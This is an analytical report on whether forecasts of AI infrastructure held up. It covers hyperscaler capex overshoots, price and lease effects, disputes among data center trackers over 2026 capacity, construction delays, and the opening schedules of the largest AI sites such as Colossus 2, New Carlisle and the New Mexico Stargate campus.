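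Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger* reports that Amazon added $20 billion to its 2026 spending plan because memory had become more expensive. Adjusted for price, its spending ratio of 1.10 falls to about 1.0, so its original forecast of how much it would buy may have been right. Microsoft said in April that higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion of the $190 billion it then planned to spend.

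Together that is $45 billion out of $410 billion, or 11%. If the other hyperscalers faced similar increases, the overshoot against the late-2025 consensus divides as follows:

- Price ratio: 1 ÷ (1 − 0.11) ≈ 1.12
- Quantity ratio: 1.47 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 1.31

On this estimate, the companies will have bought about 31% more than analysts expected, while spending 47% more. Higher prices account for about $85 billion, or a third, of the $250 billion overshoot. The true share could be smaller, since analysts may already have allowed for some price increases in late 2025. It could also be larger, because the two companies' figures cover components but not any rise in construction costs. Prices probably explain less of the misses in 2024 and 2025, before memory became so scarce.

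Higher prices also explain some of the increase in forecasts for 2027. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce now expects nine cloud companies, five American and four Chinese, to increase capex by 60% in 2027, up from its earlier forecast of 50%. The extra ten points add nearly $100 billion, based on TrendForce's 2026 total of $957 billion. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives TrendForce's reasons, which are higher server prices, parts shortages that push up quotes, and suppliers who demand payment in advance. None of these means that the companies will install more machines. Prepayments also shift spending from later years into 2027.

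Another reason spending is a poor guide to computing power is that newer chips do more work. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. At those rates, computing per watt at the largest sites doubles about every 23 months. A forecaster who predicts spending correctly could still underestimate computing power by assuming that each dollar or watt will provide only as much computing as it did last year.

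### What capex leaves out

Companies can use a data center without recording it as capex. The most common way is an operating lease, which works like ordinary rent. Microsoft includes the full value of a finance lease in its capex when the lease starts, but excludes operating leases.

Whether a lease counts as a finance lease or an operating lease depends partly on how long the company expects the building to last. If Microsoft rents a data center for 15 years and assumes it will last 15 years, the lease covers the building's whole life and normally counts as a finance lease. If it assumes 25 years, the lease covers only 60% of the building's life and can count as an operating lease. Microsoft changed its assumption from 15 to 25 years in July 2026, which cut its planned capex for the year by $15 billion without changing its investment plans. Comparing the April guidance of $190 billion with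 the eventual total would therefore show a miss, three-quarters of it due to this accounting change.

Meta also keeps some of its largest sites out of its capex by owning only part of them and renting them. According to Fitzgerald, it owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the sites from 2028 and 2029. Other investors are paying for the remaining 80%, about $33 billion. Alphabet rents cloud capacity from other companies to make up for its own shortages and counts the cost as an operating expense, according to S&P Global (2026). At the end of September, Alphabet had $152 billion of obligations that included leases yet to start.

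Hyperscaler totals also leave out other buyers. Goldman Sachs notes that the consensus of about $800 billion for 2026 excludes private AI companies and firms outside the United States, and includes some spending unrelated to AI. It estimates that AI investment in 2026 will be $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. The $800 billion total also depends on what counts as spending. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports that a similar total from the data firm FactSet includes finance leases and customer prepayments.

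As hyperscalers lease more capacity, capex increasingly understates how much they will control. Leasing also makes recent forecasts harder to judge, because a correct forecast of hyperscalers' total investment, including leases, would look too high when compared with capex alone. Analysts' 2024 forecasts were too low for capex alone, so they probably underestimated total investment by an even larger amount.

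### From spending to operation

Capital spending adds computing power after a delay, which is shorter for servers than for buildings. Alphabet said that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 was for servers and network equipment, and 35% was for data centers. Servers can start work soon after delivery, and Microsoft said it had cut the time between a new AI server's arrival and its first use by about 20% in one quarter in its biggest regions. Buildings take longer. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

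Most servers bought in 2026 go into buildings that the companies paid for earlier or rent from others, and much of the construction spending in 2026 will add no computing power until 2027 or 2028. As a result, when spending is growing fast, dividing one year's capex by the cost per gigawatt overstates the capacity that opens that year.

When a company builds its own data center, it records the capex during construction, a year or more before the site opens. For a finance lease, it records the whole amount when the lease starts, which is often close to when the site is ready. If the landlord finishes late, the tenant's capex falls that year. This is probably part of why late deliveries lowered Microsoft's 2026 figure so quickly. For a company that leases heavily, a capex shortfall can be an early sign of construction delays.

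### Could today's forecasts prove too high?

Sceptics have warned of overspending for more than two years, but so far their warnings have been premature. In July 2024 Bloomberg's *Goldman Strategists Say Big Tech's AI Splurge Worries Investors* (2024) reported that investors feared technology companies were spending too much on AI. Hyperscaler capex has since more than tripled. In April 2025 S&P Global (2025) wrote that the uncertain economy had raised questions about whether Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would reduce their spending. The consensus forecast for Amazon's spending that year was $105 billion, but by October the company expected to spend $125 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings*.

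The sceptics' main argument is about profits. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs calculation that assumed capex would average $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027. The hyperscalers would then need more than $1 trillion of annual profit to keep earning the returns investors were used to, over twice the $450 billion analysts expected for 2026. Average capex for those three years is now about $765 billion, based on Vanguard's figures. If the required profit rises in proportion, it is now more than $1.5 trillion.

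Cash is a more immediate limit. Free cash flow is the money a company has left from its operations after paying for capex. Fitzgerald finds that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and that only Microsoft's was positive in the latest quarter. Alphabet's was −$9.1 billion, although one-off payments, including a European Commission fine, made it worse. If the four companies increased capex from $730 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027, they would need another $270 billion, more than four times their free cash flow over the past year.

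They could fund some of it from growing operating cash flow, which was up 29% at Microsoft in the September quarter. The rest would have to come from lenders or shareholders. According to Goldman Sachs (2026), hyperscalers issued $108 billion of debt in 2025 and had already issued $194 billion in 2026 by the time of the bank's count. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports similar strain in a forecast by a London research firm. Oracle is the most exposed of the five, since Chalfin and Pugh expected its capex to reach 86% of its revenue, compared with 54% at Meta and 25% at Amazon.

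Investors have begun to object. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet's shares fell nearly 7% in a day in July, after it raised its guidance and had its first quarter of negative cash flow. Its filing also showed about $51 billion of support for other companies' data centers, which Alphabet would have to cover if those companies could not pay.

In December 2025 Goldman Sachs argued that hyperscalers' capital spending had room to grow because it would have to reach $700 billion in 2026 to match the telecom boom of the late 1990s as a share of the economy. The companies are on course to pass that level this year, so the comparison no longer supports higher forecasts, although passing the telecom peak does not by itself mean that spending must fall.

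Others think the money will hold out for now. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that investment relative to depreciation has exceeded its dot-com peak, but that the buildout has not yet developed the kind of financing that made the dot-com boom fragile. The main risk it identifies is that companies switch from cash to debt before returns arrive. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's buildout concludes that financing is unlikely to be what immediately limits leading AI developers' computing. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that Microsoft's strong results show a widening gap between companies that can pay from their own cash and rivals that increasingly need capital markets.

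The sceptics' case for 2027 is weak. Much of the spending is close to settled, and the consensus is still more likely to be too low than too high. Vanguard's consensus figure of about $1.1 trillion requires growth of roughly 42%, about half the 2026 rate. Alphabet expects its capex to increase significantly, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and both say they are short of capacity. Alphabet also has $924 billion of purchase commitments spread over several years, which make a sudden cut difficult.

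The case is much stronger for later years. The consensus forecast is almost flat after 2027, staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030. In S&P Global's account of past investment cycles, companies build, stretch their finances, overshoot and then cut back, without a plateau like this. The flat forecast may be an average of forecasts from analysts who expect growth to continue and others who expect a fall, in which case the consensus for 2029 could be wrong by hundreds of billions of dollars in either direction.

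## How much announced capacity was built on time?

The late deliveries that lowered Microsoft's 2026 capex are typical of the industry. Developers have opened roughly three-quarters of the capacity they scheduled for the year ahead, and a smaller share of the capacity they announced earlier than that. They still added a record amount in 2025 and will almost certainly add more in 2026.

### What developers delivered

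Trackers disagree about how much capacity opened, even in past years. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) uses data from Aterio, which tracks individual sites through permits, official announcements and satellite images. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) relies on weekly satellite images, which show when crews clear the land, put up the first structure and finish construction. Sightline Climate keeps a database of projects above 50 MW announced since the start of 2024, and Axios reports Sightline's total for 2025.

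| Tracker | Area | 2024 | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, from Aterio data | US | 6.4 GW | 8.5 GW | about 13.7 GW |
| SynMax | US | – | about 11 GW | 14–16 GW |
| Sightline Climate | World | – | nearly 6 GW | 8–11 GW |

Sightline's total for the world is about half of SynMax's total for the United States. Sightline leaves out smaller sites and anything announced before 2024, and many of the data centers that opened in 2025 were announced before then. The gap between Aterio and SynMax is harder to explain, since both cover the same country and year. They may count partly opened sites differently, or one may measure IT capacity and the other facility power. Scoring a forecast against SynMax's 2025 figure instead of Aterio's would give a ratio about 30% higher.

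The 2026 column contains forecasts because no tracker has published a full-year count. According to Aterio's data, 2.2 GW opened in the first quarter. To reach Goldman's total, developers would have to add 3.8 GW in each of the other three quarters, 1.7 times the first-quarter pace, and the Texas audit will make that harder.

Customers take new space almost as soon as it opens. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that vacancy in the main US markets fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, so tenants have little spare space if a new site is late.

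### Schedules against deliveries

The best long-run figure is from Goldman Sachs, which found that about 72% of US data centers scheduled to open within the next four quarters opened on time. Three other comparisons are possible, but two depend on SynMax's forecast for 2026.

| Schedule | Due in | Scheduled | Opened | Actual-to-forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sites due within a year (Aterio) | several years | – | – | 0.72 |
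| Large sites worldwide (Sightline) | 2025 | about 8 GW | nearly 6 GW | 0.74 |
| US projects listed in September 2025 (SynMax) | 2025 and 2026 | 35 GW | 25–27 GW (provisional) | 0.71–0.77 |
| US projects when first announced for 2026 (SynMax) | 2026 | over 30 GW | 14–16 GW (provisional) | about 0.5 |

The difference between the last row and the others is probably mostly due to how far ahead the projections were made. The September 2025 list came out when part of the period was already over, while the announcements of more than 30 GW for 2026 came earlier and covered nearly 600 projects. Goldman also allows for this, expecting about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year to open on time and about 50% over the next two years.

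SynMax's adjustment to the September 2025 list has held up well so far. SynMax's *Beyond the Hype* identified just over 8 GW of the 35 GW as likely to be late because satellite images showed no construction at those sites. Removing it left about 27 GW, at the top of the range now likely. But both the adjustment and the current range come from SynMax, and its forecast for 2026 has changed. In April, it put the likely total at around 10 GW. In July, SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* put the total at 14–16 GW and described that range as the company's consistent view since January.

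Surveys also give different shares of late projects because they define lateness differently. The property firm JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) found that over half of projects faced delays in 2025. SynMax estimated that about 40% of US projects due in 2026 were at risk of opening more than three months late. Sightline found that 26% of 2025's expected capacity slipped. These results are compatible because a site due in March that opens in October is late but still opens in the planned year, so its delay doesn't affect the accuracy of an annual forecast.

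### The 2026 dispute

The dispute began in February 2026 with Sightline's *Data center outlook*, in which Wang (2026) counted about 140 large projects due that year, totaling at least 16 GW. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction, although large sites typically take 12 to 18 months to build. Besides the 26% of projects that had slipped in 2025, another 10% had moved their opening dates without much notice. Based on that record, Wang expected 30 to 50% of the 2026 capacity to be late.

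Those figures covered the whole world, according to Sightline Climate's (2026) press release, but many news reports applied them to the United States. TechSpot, for example, reported that 30 to 50% of AI data centers planned in the US for 2026 would be delayed or canceled. Sightline had forecast delays, and according to Latitude Media it had recorded only nine cancellations. That count may be low, since Wang also told E&E News that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). In late July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, still gave the outdated figure of 5 GW as the amount under construction, this time from a report by a firm called Currence.

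Sightline's figures are hard to reconcile. If 30 to 50% of the 16 GW is late, then 8 to 11 GW opens in 2026. Only 5 GW was under construction in February, so another 3 to 6 GW would have to come from projects that had not visibly started and needed at least a year to build. Either Sightline missed a lot of construction, or even its pessimistic forecast was too high.

SynMax's study appeared in the Financial Times in April. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* summarizes it, along with denials from OpenAI, Oracle and other companies, which said their projects were on schedule. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* explains the method. SynMax notes when land clearing starts and when the first structure goes up, then uses the build times of earlier sites to estimate a range of opening dates. It gives four examples:

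| Building | Land cleared | Announced opening | SynMax's median estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC01 | September 2025 | June 2026 | April 2027 | about 10 months late |
| CLT04 | March 2026 | June 2026 | December 2027 | about 17 months late |
| CMH-02-1 | July 2025 | June 2026 | December 2026 | 6 months late |
| CMH-02-2 | February 2026 | December 2027 | May 2027 | about 8 months early |

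SynMax expects these buildings to take 15 to 21 months from land clearing to opening, but the developer of CLT04 had allowed less than four months. Anyone who knew when the land was cleared could have rejected the June date without waiting to see how construction went.

SynMax's satellite-based estimates can also be too pessimistic. Galaxy opened the first phase of its Helios campus in Texas, which serves the cloud company CoreWeave, in early July 2026. The project database that SynMax uses still listed a November 30 opening, and SynMax had estimated early October. Helios is a converted Bitcoin mine that already had buildings and a power connection, so there was little new construction for satellites to detect.

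### SemiAnalysis's reply

In June, SemiAnalysis rejected the claim that half of 2026 capacity was in trouble. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) argue that Sightline's sample is skewed because it consists mainly of large, publicly announced projects, including many from inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to slip. They say it underrepresents the hyperscalers' less publicized sites, which make up much of the actual construction.

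They also argue that most of the "delayed" capacity was never realistic for 2026. Data City in Texas, for example, was announced as a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work there. Another Texas developer, Cloudburst, planned 50 MW for 2026 at a site that could eventually reach 1.2 GW, but some public estimates counted all of it as due that year. SemiAnalysis puts projects like these in 2028 or later. It considers a project speculative until the developer has at least two of land, a power source and approved permits.

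SemiAnalysis's main evidence is that its own forecast has barely changed. Over six months, it changed its year-end 2026 forecast for North America by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for colocation sites, which developers build and lease to others. SemiAnalysis argues that if half the year's capacity were delayed, it would have had to cut its forecast, because it reviews every site many times a year.

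The criticism of Sightline's sample is convincing. Sightline's world total for 2025 was well below two separate estimates for the United States alone, so Sightline clearly missed many sites. Other counts of capacity under construction were also much higher than 5 GW, although they include sites due after 2026. Arnold reports more than 23 GW of IT capacity under construction worldwide in September 2025. GlobeSt (2026) cites a JLL figure of more than 35 GW for North America at the end of 2025, and MSCI's *The data center boom* (2025) gives more than 47 GW worldwide.

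The stable forecast is weaker evidence. SemiAnalysis sells it to investors and technology companies, so the company has a commercial interest in defending it, just as SynMax and Sightline have in promoting theirs. If SemiAnalysis underestimates how long it takes to test and commission a site, its total could also hold steady until the autumn and then miss by several gigawatts as December openings move into spring. The company cites as correct its forecast that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026, but that date has not arrived, and the figure matches CoreWeave's own guidance.

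According to SynMax, SemiAnalysis's total for 2026 is 21 GW. SynMax says that land had not been cleared for about 2 GW of this by July, and that several more gigawatts could open in time only if construction went faster than usual. It therefore estimates 14–16 GW.

The historical record gives a similar answer. Goldman forecasts 11.5 GW for the last three quarters of 2026 after counting only 60% of scheduled capacity, which implies a schedule of about 19 GW. Adding the 2.2 GW from the first quarter gives about 21 GW, the same as SemiAnalysis's total. If 72% of that opens on time, about 15 GW will be built. SemiAnalysis would reply that it has already removed the unrealistic projects, so a further discount would count the same risk twice. A year-end total near 20 GW would support SemiAnalysis's approach, while one near 15 GW would suggest that even a carefully filtered list needs a discount.

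### How much of 2027 has started?

It is too early to score forecasts for 2027, but analysts are already using data on construction starts to predict a shortfall. RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?* reports a May 2026 finding by JP Morgan that more than 60% of the capacity originally planned for 2027 was not yet under construction. SynMax gave the same figure in the Financial Times a month earlier, according to Delfineo's *US data-centre delays threaten to choke AI expansion* (2026). The two findings may rest on the same data, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

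Whether 60% is alarming depends on how long construction takes. Suppose capacity opens evenly over 2027. If a site takes 12 months to build, any site due after May 2027 could start after May 2026 and still open on time. Those sites make up 58% of the year's capacity, so it would be almost normal for 60% not to have started. If a site takes 18 months, only sites due in December, about 8% of capacity, could start that late, and about half of the year's capacity would already be behind schedule.

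SynMax's evidence on construction speed is mixed. SynMax found that the typical build in 2025 took five months less than in its older data, and that very large sites went up as fast as smaller ones. Meta built fastest, by installing chips in fabric tents while crews finished the permanent buildings. But the four examples above suggest that build times of 15 to 21 months are still normal, which would make many of the unstarted 2027 projects late.

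*Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (MEED, 2026), by two GlobalData analysts, counts 583 projects announced worldwide in 2025, of which 526 had not begun construction by June 2026. It rates only 31 of those as highly likely to go ahead and 387 as having a medium chance. The 90% that had not started is weak evidence of delay, because the analysts estimate that an AI data center usually takes two to three years or more to permit, power and build. The 149 projects announced in 2023 that still had not started are stronger evidence, but the article doesn't give the total announced that year.

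Forecasts for 2026 and 2027 combined differ by more than a factor of two:

- Goldman expects about 50 GW in the United States, most of it in 2027.
- Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* (2026) expects 33 GW worldwide, 63% of it in North America, or about 21 GW.
- SynMax says that the sites with cleared land, just under 35 GW, cover all US openings from 2025 to 2027. Subtracting its own figures for 2025 and 2026 leaves about 9 GW for 2027.

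SynMax's ceiling is probably too low because it counts only land cleared since April 2025, and a fast builder could clear a site in late 2026 and open it by the end of 2027. Goldman's figure looks too high because its own data suggest that half of what developers schedule two years ahead will be late.

### Two late sites, by date

Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, is the tenant of a planned 300 MW campus in New Jersey. The developer, DataOne, had never built a data center in the United States. It planned to save time with precast concrete and prefabricated parts. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstruct the schedule from company statements and satellite images:

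| Capacity | Promised in March 2025 | Delivered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | July 2025 | about October 2025 | 3 months |
| 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| 100 MW | December 2025 | not by February 2026 | at least 2 months |

At the end of 2025, about 25 MW of the promised 100 MW was live, an actual-to-forecast ratio of 0.25. Late equipment from a few suppliers caused two months of the delay. The shell then went up quickly, but the power and cooling systems took far longer. In September, an executive on the project said the first 50 MW was about to be delivered, but in mid-December workers were still installing chillers for half of it.

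Even so, 50 MW in 10 or 11 months is fast by industry standards. Comparing the site with DataOne's own announcement would make one of the quicker builders look like one of the worst, because the forecast was bad.

Core Scientific, a former Bitcoin mining company, is converting sites to host AI chips for CoreWeave, including one in Denton, Texas. Its schedule slipped in several steps:

- In its results for the third quarter of 2024, it planned to begin delivering capacity by the end of June 2025.
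- A quarter later, it added 70 MW to the plan for Denton, reported permitting problems, and promised CoreWeave 250 MW across its sites by the end of 2025. Design changes to Nvidia's GB200 system also forced it to rework the buildings.
- In its second-quarter report for 2025, it blamed weather and construction for further delays.
- On October 29, 2025, satellite images of Denton showed several buildings without chillers, and SemiAnalysis concluded that Core Scientific would miss the 250 MW target.

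Satellite images showed two months before the deadline that the chillers were missing, so they gave a better forecast than the company's guidance. SemiAnalysis doesn't say how much was running at year-end, so we know only that the ratio is below 1. Core Scientific also replaced its date for starting deliveries with a date for finishing a larger amount. Changing a plan this way can hide a delay, because a tracker that records only the latest target would miss the change.

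### Why sites open late

Shortages of equipment and workers are the most common causes of delay, according to Goldman. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that one part that transformers can't ship without now takes three to five years to arrive. Several large manufacturers have already sold the next three to four years of output from their main equipment lines, and a factory that Hitachi Energy announced in 2025 will not open until 2028. Buyers pay deposits to hold a place in the queue, which favors companies with cash. Electricians and pipe fitters are also scarce, which has raised labor costs at remote sites by as much as 30%.

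These shortages delay sites both before and during construction. SynMax thinks the main bottleneck comes before construction, since projects already being built are mostly on schedule. Its examples support this, because the developers with the longest delays had started building too late to meet their dates. Nebius and Core Scientific had problems during construction, but both had set dates that left almost no room for delays.

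Inexperience also contributes to delays, mostly because newcomers promise too much. Wang told Latitude Media that smaller and newer developers had the worst delays, and Knuhtsen and colleagues agree. Yet SynMax found that construction speed depended more on the building method than on the company. Meta, one of the most experienced builders, set the speed record with its tents, but its 11 projects as a group took longer than the industry average. Experienced operators probably look more punctual partly because they order equipment years ahead and announce more realistic dates.

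Duplicate applications also inflate the number of delays, since a tracker may record a developer's unused alternative sites as late. Some developers install their own generators because a grid connection can take seven to ten years in some cities, but turbines ordered in 2025 may not arrive until between 2028 and 2030.

### How much of the delay comes from local opposition?

Opposition to data centers has grown quickly. The research firm Data Center Watch counted at least 75 US projects, worth more than $130 billion, that were delayed or canceled in the first quarter of 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Data center hate is snowballing*). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in three months. New York passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centers, and about a dozen states have considered similar measures.

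At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, including servers, $130 billion would pay for about 3.4 GW of capacity. If the announced values cover only land, buildings and utility works, at $12 billion per gigawatt, the same sum would pay for closer to 11 GW. Data Center Watch notes that regulation and grid problems also held up projects, so opposition does not account for the whole amount.

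Little of that capacity was due in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that most of the rejected projects had no equipment on order and no grid agreement, and that the counties with moratoriums had no data centers. Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban passed by the legislature, had less than 5 MW planned. Opposition to projects already under way is rarer but can delay them by years. SemiAnalysis expects one Oracle campus in New Mexico, where residents fought the permits and a gas pipeline, to open in 2029. In June 2026, Oracle was still telling investors that deliveries would begin in the first half of 2027.

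Opposition probably explains a small part of the late capacity in 2026, and equipment, labor and unrealistic dates explain most of it. Opposition should explain a larger share for sites due in 2028 and later, because those projects are seeking permits now. Fortune (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects no national moratorium and sees the accumulation of local decisions as the real constraint. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that in November the analytics firm Orennia estimated the midterm elections had put 191 GW of planned capacity at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

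Developers have not slowed down in response. *Q4 2026 Data Center Activity Report* (Hispa, 2026) counts 819 new US project announcements from January to October 2026, compared with 764 in all of 2025. LandGate, which published the count, sells data to developers looking for sites. If local governments reject more projects and developers announce more to compensate, the share of announced capacity that opens will fall, even if developers build more gigawatts each year.

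## Did the largest AI sites open when their owners said they would?

Most of the largest sites opened several months later than their owners or outside trackers expected. Opening dates matter because AI companies train their most capable models at sites like these. At the end of 2025, none of the sites Epoch AI tracks had 1 GW of total facility power. By late November 2026, three did: Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana; OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas; and Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (founded by Elon Musk as xAI).

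### How trackers measure a site

Companies rarely disclose how much of a site is running, so most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI. Where its staff can count the cooling units in satellite images, they calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. If they know which chips a site holds, they multiply the number of chips by the power each chip's server draws, and add 14% for other IT equipment. This method is more reliable, but they can't use it as often.

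Abilene is one of the best-documented sites. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), the developer Crusoe disclosed that each building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so eight buildings hold 400,000. Epoch AI counts each Blackwell as about 2.5 Nvidia H100s, an older chip, based on peak speed, so the site has the computing power of about 1 million H100s. Epoch AI also compared six estimates of facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW, or about 1.2 GW for the whole site.

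Opening dates are less certain than sizes. Epoch AI assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. For sites that have held the computing record, Epoch AI expects 80% of its dates to be within three months of the true date and 80% of its computing estimates to be within a factor of 1.3. For other sites, the margins are six months and a factor of 1.5.

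Epoch AI has twice counted buildings at Abilene as operational too early. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described two buildings as probably fully operational in late September 2025, but Epoch AI's June 2026 data show only one building's worth of computing there at that time. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported 0.6 GW running at the site, but a later version of the same report (Stewart and Cottier, 2026) gives 0.3 GW. A building can look finished from above while workers are still installing and testing the equipment inside.

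Epoch AI's coverage has also grown quickly. In November 2025 it tracked 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. In July 2026 it tracked more than 60 sites with about 27%, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026). By September it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI, and by late November it covered 99. Its totals have therefore grown because it found more sites as well as because of new construction.

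Estimates for individual sites can also change sharply within days. In two versions of its data published three days apart in late November, Epoch AI raised Colossus 2 from 946 to 1,246 MW of IT power and Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio from at most 473 to 676 MW. Epoch AI was probably catching up with earlier construction, since the companies almost certainly didn't switch on 500 MW in three days. Anyone scoring a forecast for Prometheus against the second version would have used a capacity figure more than 40% higher than in the first.

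### Promises and outcomes by site

Some of the owners' promises in the table come from tracker websites such as TensorFeed, which are less reliable than company filings. "Projected" marks Epoch AI's forecasts.

| Site | Earlier promise or projection | Later change | Latest count (IT power, late November 2026 unless dated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | – | Grew from 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 to 276,000 | 340 MW (June) |
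| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Musk: 1 GW in January 2026, 1.5 GW in April | Projected: 1,531 MW in early 2027 | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | Over 1 million chips by the end of 2025 | Projected: 1,925 MW in 2028 | 1,037 MW |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1.2 GW of facility power in 2026 | OpenAI dropped an expansion to 2.1 GW | 824 MW |
| Shackelford County, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | First building ready for its tenant in late 2026 | Projected: 2.0 GW of facility power in late 2028 | None (April) |
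| Milam County, Texas (SoftBank, for OpenAI) | 1.5 GW by 2027, together with a site in Ohio | Projected: 1.2 GW of facility power in late 2028 | None (April) |
| New Mexico (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Operating in late 2026 | Oracle: first deliveries in the first half of 2027 | None |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Projected: about 1 GW of facility power in March 2026 | – | 636 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | Projected: first phase in March 2026, complete in September 2027 | Projected: complete in the second quarter of 2028 | About 450,000 H100 equivalents (May) |
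| Prometheus (Meta) | Projected: 1 GW of facility power in May 2026 | Projected: 1 million H100 equivalents by October | 676 MW |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | 5 GW by 2030 | Projected: first phase in January 2028 | None |

Musk's dates for Colossus 2 were the most optimistic. According to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*, his company built Colossus 1, its first Memphis site, by filling a disused appliance factory with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. But it already had that building, and Colossus 2 took longer.

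On January 17, 2026, Musk announced on X that Colossus 2 was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would grow to 1.5 GW in April. According to Epoch AI's data, the site had about 280,000 H100 equivalents that month, which would need only about a third of a gigawatt, including cooling. The site passed 1 GW of facility power between early April and mid-August, three to seven months after Musk's announcement, and reached 1.5 GW between mid-August and late November. It still hasn't reached 1.5 GW of IT power, if that is what Musk meant.

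In early December, Musk made a bolder promise, that Colossus 2 would about double in size within about 30 days (Winer, 2026, *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*). That would bring it to nearly 2.5 GW. In August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* projected 1.5 GW for the first quarter of 2027. To keep the promise, SpaceXAI would have to add as much capacity in a month as it has added since construction began in early 2025. That is plausible only if most of the new equipment is already in place.

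### New Carlisle was close to its schedule

In early 2024, the New Carlisle site was corn and soybean fields. By the second half of 2025, Amazon had seven buildings running there at about 525 MW, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. Amazon planned 23 more, which would bring the site to 2.2 GW. Anthropic uses the site, which runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

*Every data center we're tracking* reports that New Carlisle had about 500,000 Trainium2 chips in October 2025 and a target of over a million by the end of the year. Epoch AI's figure for October is 300,000 H100 equivalents, so each Trainium2 counts as about 0.6 of an H100, and the target was about 600,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 470,000 in late December and 690,000 in late March.

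Amazon therefore had nearly 80% of the target on time and all of it within three months. If the target covered every Amazon site that Anthropic uses, Amazon may have met it on time, because its campus in Madison County, Mississippi, had another 210,000 H100 equivalents. Those would bring the December total to 680,000.

Amazon's repeated use of one design probably helped. Epoch AI identified the Mississippi campus by comparing its buildings with those in New Carlisle, Indiana. New Carlisle was the first tracked site to pass 1 GW of IT power, but it is a little over half its planned size. The rest is due by 2028, so it is too early to say whether Amazon will finish on time.

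### New Mexico's buildings have started, but its power supply is stuck

The worst delay so far is at a 2.2 GW campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. STACK Infrastructure is developing it, Oracle will own the chips, and OpenAI will use them. The public schedule called for construction to start in late 2025 and operations to start a year later. Construction did begin on time, and satellite images from February 2026 show foundation work. The campus was to make its own electricity from natural gas, and Knuhtsen and colleagues use public filings to show how that plan stalled:

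- **November and December 2025.** The developer applied for permits for two gas-fired power plants. State regulators found that they could emit up to 521 and 388 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The developer had asked for limits just under 250 tons each, the level at which stricter rules apply.
- **March 2026.** After about 7,155 public comments, the state ordered a hearing and moved its decision from April to July. The State Land Office also refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land.
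- **April 2026.** Oracle replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons. But fuel cells also run on gas, so the site still needed the pipeline.
- **May 2026.** The pipeline lost its chance of fast federal approval because the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. Federal regulators began a full review, which made the contractual start date of August 15 impossible.

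Knuhtsen and colleagues therefore expect first power in 2029, about two years after Oracle's date. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projected in September that the site would have 5.1 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2028.

The 2029 forecast is the most convincing because it accounts for the gas supply. Satellite images can show whether a building is on schedule, but not whether a pipeline has a permit. Oracle could still find another source of power, and it's too early to tell whether any of the three dates is right.

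### Abilene reached full size without its expansion

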